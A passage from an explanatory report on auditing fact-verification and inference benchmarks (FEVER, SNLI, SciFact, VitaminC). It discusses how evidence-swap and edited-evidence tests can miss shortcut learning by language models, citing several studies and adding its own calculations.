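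FEVER's construction makes it useful for a model to check whether the evidence is on the same topic as the claim. Thorne and colleagues paired the "not enough information" claims with random Wikipedia sentences and the other claims with the correct evidence. Their better model then classified 88.0 percent of claims correctly. When they instead took the sentences for the "not enough information" claims from the page nearest to each claim, it classified 80.8 percent correctly.

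The order reversed when the system had to find its own evidence and got credit for a verdict only if that evidence was right. The model trained on random sentences scored 23.5 percent, and the other scored 32.6 percent. The first model had learned to abstain on unrelated text, but the search returned related text that didn't settle the claim, and the model often labeled this as support or refutation.

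### The label written in the evidence

Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI that a model can solve without any inference. In one version, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction".

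A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance here, because every hypothesis has all three labels equally often. A model that also sees the premise can score 100 percent by copying it. After a swap, the premise is a random label name, which matches the item's label a third of the time. The result is

ΔEvi = 1 − 1/3 = 0.667

This is within the range of the language models' results on FEVER, although the task requires reading only one word. The metadata screen would find nothing either, because fields computed from the hypothesis predict only a third of the labels correctly. The MPDS is therefore 0.333 and the chance-corrected score is 0 (own calculations). An auditor who relied on both measurements would pass this benchmark.

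A model trained on the premises alone would expose the trick at once. To defeat that check as well, Feng and colleagues hid the label in a combination of two code words, one added to the premise and the other to the hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
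| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so neither code word alone predicts the label, but the two together always determine it. In the most extreme version, the dataset consists of only these nine pairs, and both partial-input baselines score at chance. A model that has memorized the table again has a ΔEvi of 0.667 on a large set of such pairs, because a random premise code gives each label equally often (own calculation).

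SciBERT's chance-level score from SNLI's premises alone therefore rules out a clue to the label in the premises, but not one that appears only when premise and hypothesis are combined. Shao reports no evidence-only baseline for FEVER. One would be especially relevant there because the word-based classifier's 13-point drop suggests that the evidence alone contains some information about the label.

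Feng and colleagues also looked for combined patterns in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.10 percent from the hypothesis alone and 88.28 percent with the premise. With the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 percent. Adding that noun gave about a quarter of the improvement from adding the whole premise (own calculation).

In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. Given only the hypothesis, the model wrongly predicted entailment. Given the hypothesis and the word "camera", it correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling.

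Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. The model can't have checked whether this boy was crying, though the noun is arguably weak evidence because a camera does make a smile more likely. The model's use of the noun would still count as use of the evidence in a swap. If 70.10 percent is close to the best possible score from the hypothesis alone, such a model would have a ΔEvi of at least about 0.045 (own calculation).

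### Word overlap and pairs that still fit

The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which counts changed answers after a swap, has a similar weakness. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on word overlap can score almost perfectly, because two randomly paired texts share few words. The same model would fail HANS, a test set designed to detect such shortcuts.

Word overlap between claim and evidence is a clue to the label in FEVER. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that it averages 69 percent for supported claims, 59 percent for refuted ones and 54 percent for those without enough information. These differences are too small for overlap alone to explain the models' high scores. But a random passage would usually share far fewer words with the claim, so a model that used overlap even partly could easily detect the swap.

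Swaps can also make a model seem to depend on the evidence less than it does, because some of the new pairs still have a definite answer. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out for this reason. Their estimate that 70 percent of pairs are neutral comes from only 50 checks, so the true share could be from about 56 to 81 percent (own calculation).

One of those pairs combined a caption about a man at a chalkboard with the hypothesis that a person in a hat is walking over rough ground with a big bag. SNLI's conventions treat the man and the person in the hat as the same person, so the right answer is "contradiction". If that had also been the original label, a model that used the premise correctly would have given the same answer before and after the swap, and the test would have counted it as ignoring the premise.

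Elazar and colleagues also point out that the test drops items the model originally labeled neutral, so a high score can't rule out that the model doesn't use part of the input on those items.

### Pairs that never occur in the benchmark

Random swaps can also create unnatural pairs, a general problem with permutation importance. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses a simulation to show how such pairs can make a useless input look important. The outcome depends on one input, *x*₁, and a little noise. A second input, *x*₂, has no effect but is strongly correlated with *x*₁, so the data contain almost no points where one is high and the other low. A random forest trained on these data has to extrapolate to that region. Some of its trees use outcomes from points where both inputs are high, and others from points where both are low, so the prediction there depends on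 *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many points into this region and raises the error.

The researchers controlled the noise and both inputs, so they knew that *x*₂ was irrelevant. With a real benchmark, an auditor can't tell as easily whether a drop comes from lost information or from a model's odd behavior on unfamiliar input.

SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis for its own caption, so a model trained only on SNLI has rarely seen two unrelated texts together and may not have learned to label them neutral. FEVER models may have seen many such pairs labeled "not enough information", although Shao doesn't say which text came with those claims. This may partly explain why the language models lost far more points on FEVER than on SNLI. This explanation would also fit Elazar and colleagues' finding that training T5 on swapped pairs made it much more attentive.

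Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing an input only with values that are plausible given the others, or retraining the model without the input. In their simulations, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order. Retraining produces a new model and so no longer tests the original one, while replacement requires a way to generate plausible values. Newer methods by Borgonovo and colleagues generate them by adjusting a number's rank in its column, which has no obvious equivalent for a passage of text.

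### Harder tests

For text, the auditor can instead choose replacements that a shallow reader is less likely to notice. Suppose a claim and the passage both say that a film earned 25 million dollars. The table shows how three shallow readers would respond to four changes to the passage (constructed example; "NEI" means "not enough information").

| Reader | Random passage | Passage about the film that omits its earnings | Figure changed to 15 million | Figure written as 25,000,000 |
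|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | NEI | NEI | Refuted | Supported |
| Supports any claim on the same topic | NEI | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Supports any claim that shares most of its words with the passage | NEI | NEI | Supported | Supported |
| Looks for exactly the same figure | NEI | NEI | Refuted | Refuted |

All three shallow readers behave correctly after a random swap, and each fails at least one of the other tests.

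In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa several times on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be checked against research abstracts, changing only the text that came with the "not enough information" claims each time. They then tested the model on 54 claims with related passages that two people had judged insufficient.

The model trained with unrelated text recognized only 21.6 percent of these passages as insufficient and answered "Supported" for 57.4 percent. But it was nearly perfect on new items with unrelated text. A random swap also produces unrelated text, so the model would probably have had a high ΔEvi. Recognition rose to 69.1 percent when training used insufficient passages that shared many words with the claim, and to 91.5 percent when it used a mixture of five kinds of text.

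A model can also lose this ability. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3 percent of the passages before fine-tuning, partly because it abstained too often in general. After fine-tuning that used a fixed placeholder for missing evidence, it recognized 1.1 percent.

The main drawback is that people have to check the replacements. Of Qiu and colleagues' 250 candidate passages that were supposed to be insufficient, 27 turned out to support or refute the claim, or to be ambiguous or invalid. Without that check, the auditor would count some correct verdicts as failures. After removing these and the easier cases, and keeping related items out of the test set, they had only 54 left for testing. That was enough to detect large differences but not small ones. A same-topic swap also tests only whether the reader recognizes insufficient evidence, so a reader that passes could still confuse support with refutation.

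*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used Wikipedia's revision history to find small edits that change the verdict on a claim. For each factual change to a sentence, annotators wrote one claim that the old version supported and the new one refuted, and another for which the reverse was true. When the two versions didn't contradict each other, they used the label "not enough information" instead of "refuted".

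The language model ALBERT, trained on FEVER, scored 95.1 percent on FEVER's own test. When Schuster and colleagues gave it FEVER claims with evidence edited to call for a different verdict, it changed its answer in only 55.5 percent of cases. Adding the new data to its training raised this to 85.9 percent, while its FEVER score fell slightly to 94.2 percent. The two models score almost the same on FEVER, and a random swap might not distinguish them either, because a model can pass it without noticing small changes in the evidence.

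To find the edits, annotators examined 304,671 revisions that a classifier had selected as promising. Only 107,056 of them, or 35 percent, changed a fact. Most of these changes involved quantities and other things that often change or need correcting, so annotators also had to invent edits for other kinds of fact.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) used this dataset to test a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,227 selected pairs in which only a number in the evidence differed. Without extra training, the model judged both versions correctly in 84.3 percent of the pairs. After training on claims with altered numbers, it did so in only 54.5 percent, although it caught 97.7 percent of the false claims created by such alterations.

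In one case, the model labeled "$24.9 million" as supporting a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough for the edits it had been trained on. Because a model can pass one kind of edit test and fail another, the auditor needs several kinds.

A correct answer to an edited item can still rest on poor reasoning. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses edits for training that must change both the answer and the first reasoning step that depends on the altered fact. An auditor could apply the same requirement in a test. In a separate check of 2,598 responses to questions that needed several facts, 2,114 answers were right, but at least 200 of those came with written reasoning that contained an unsupported step, addressed the wrong question or didn't establish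 the answer (own calculation). The requirement would make the test stricter, but passing it wouldn't prove that the model reasoned well, because written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

A reader that rejects any claim with an unfamiliar number will pass many tests in which the edit makes a true claim false. To detect this, the auditor also needs edits that leave the claim true. Aarnes and Setty made both kinds by replacing an exact figure in a true claim with a range that either included the right value or didn't. They edited the claims rather than the evidence, but the same reasoning applies to edited evidence.

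| Model | Correct when the claim stays true | Correct when the claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with random replacement numbers | 18.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with six kinds of edit | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no extra training | 82.4% | 93.4% |

The model trained on unedited claims looks excellent in one column, and the model trained with random numbers looks excellent in the other. Their averages over the two columns are 52 and 56 percent, respectively, barely better than guessing between true and false (own calculation).

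Software can easily make such edits to numbers by following fixed rules, for example by writing "350" in words. Rewording other facts is riskier because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, so someone has to confirm that the original label is still correct.
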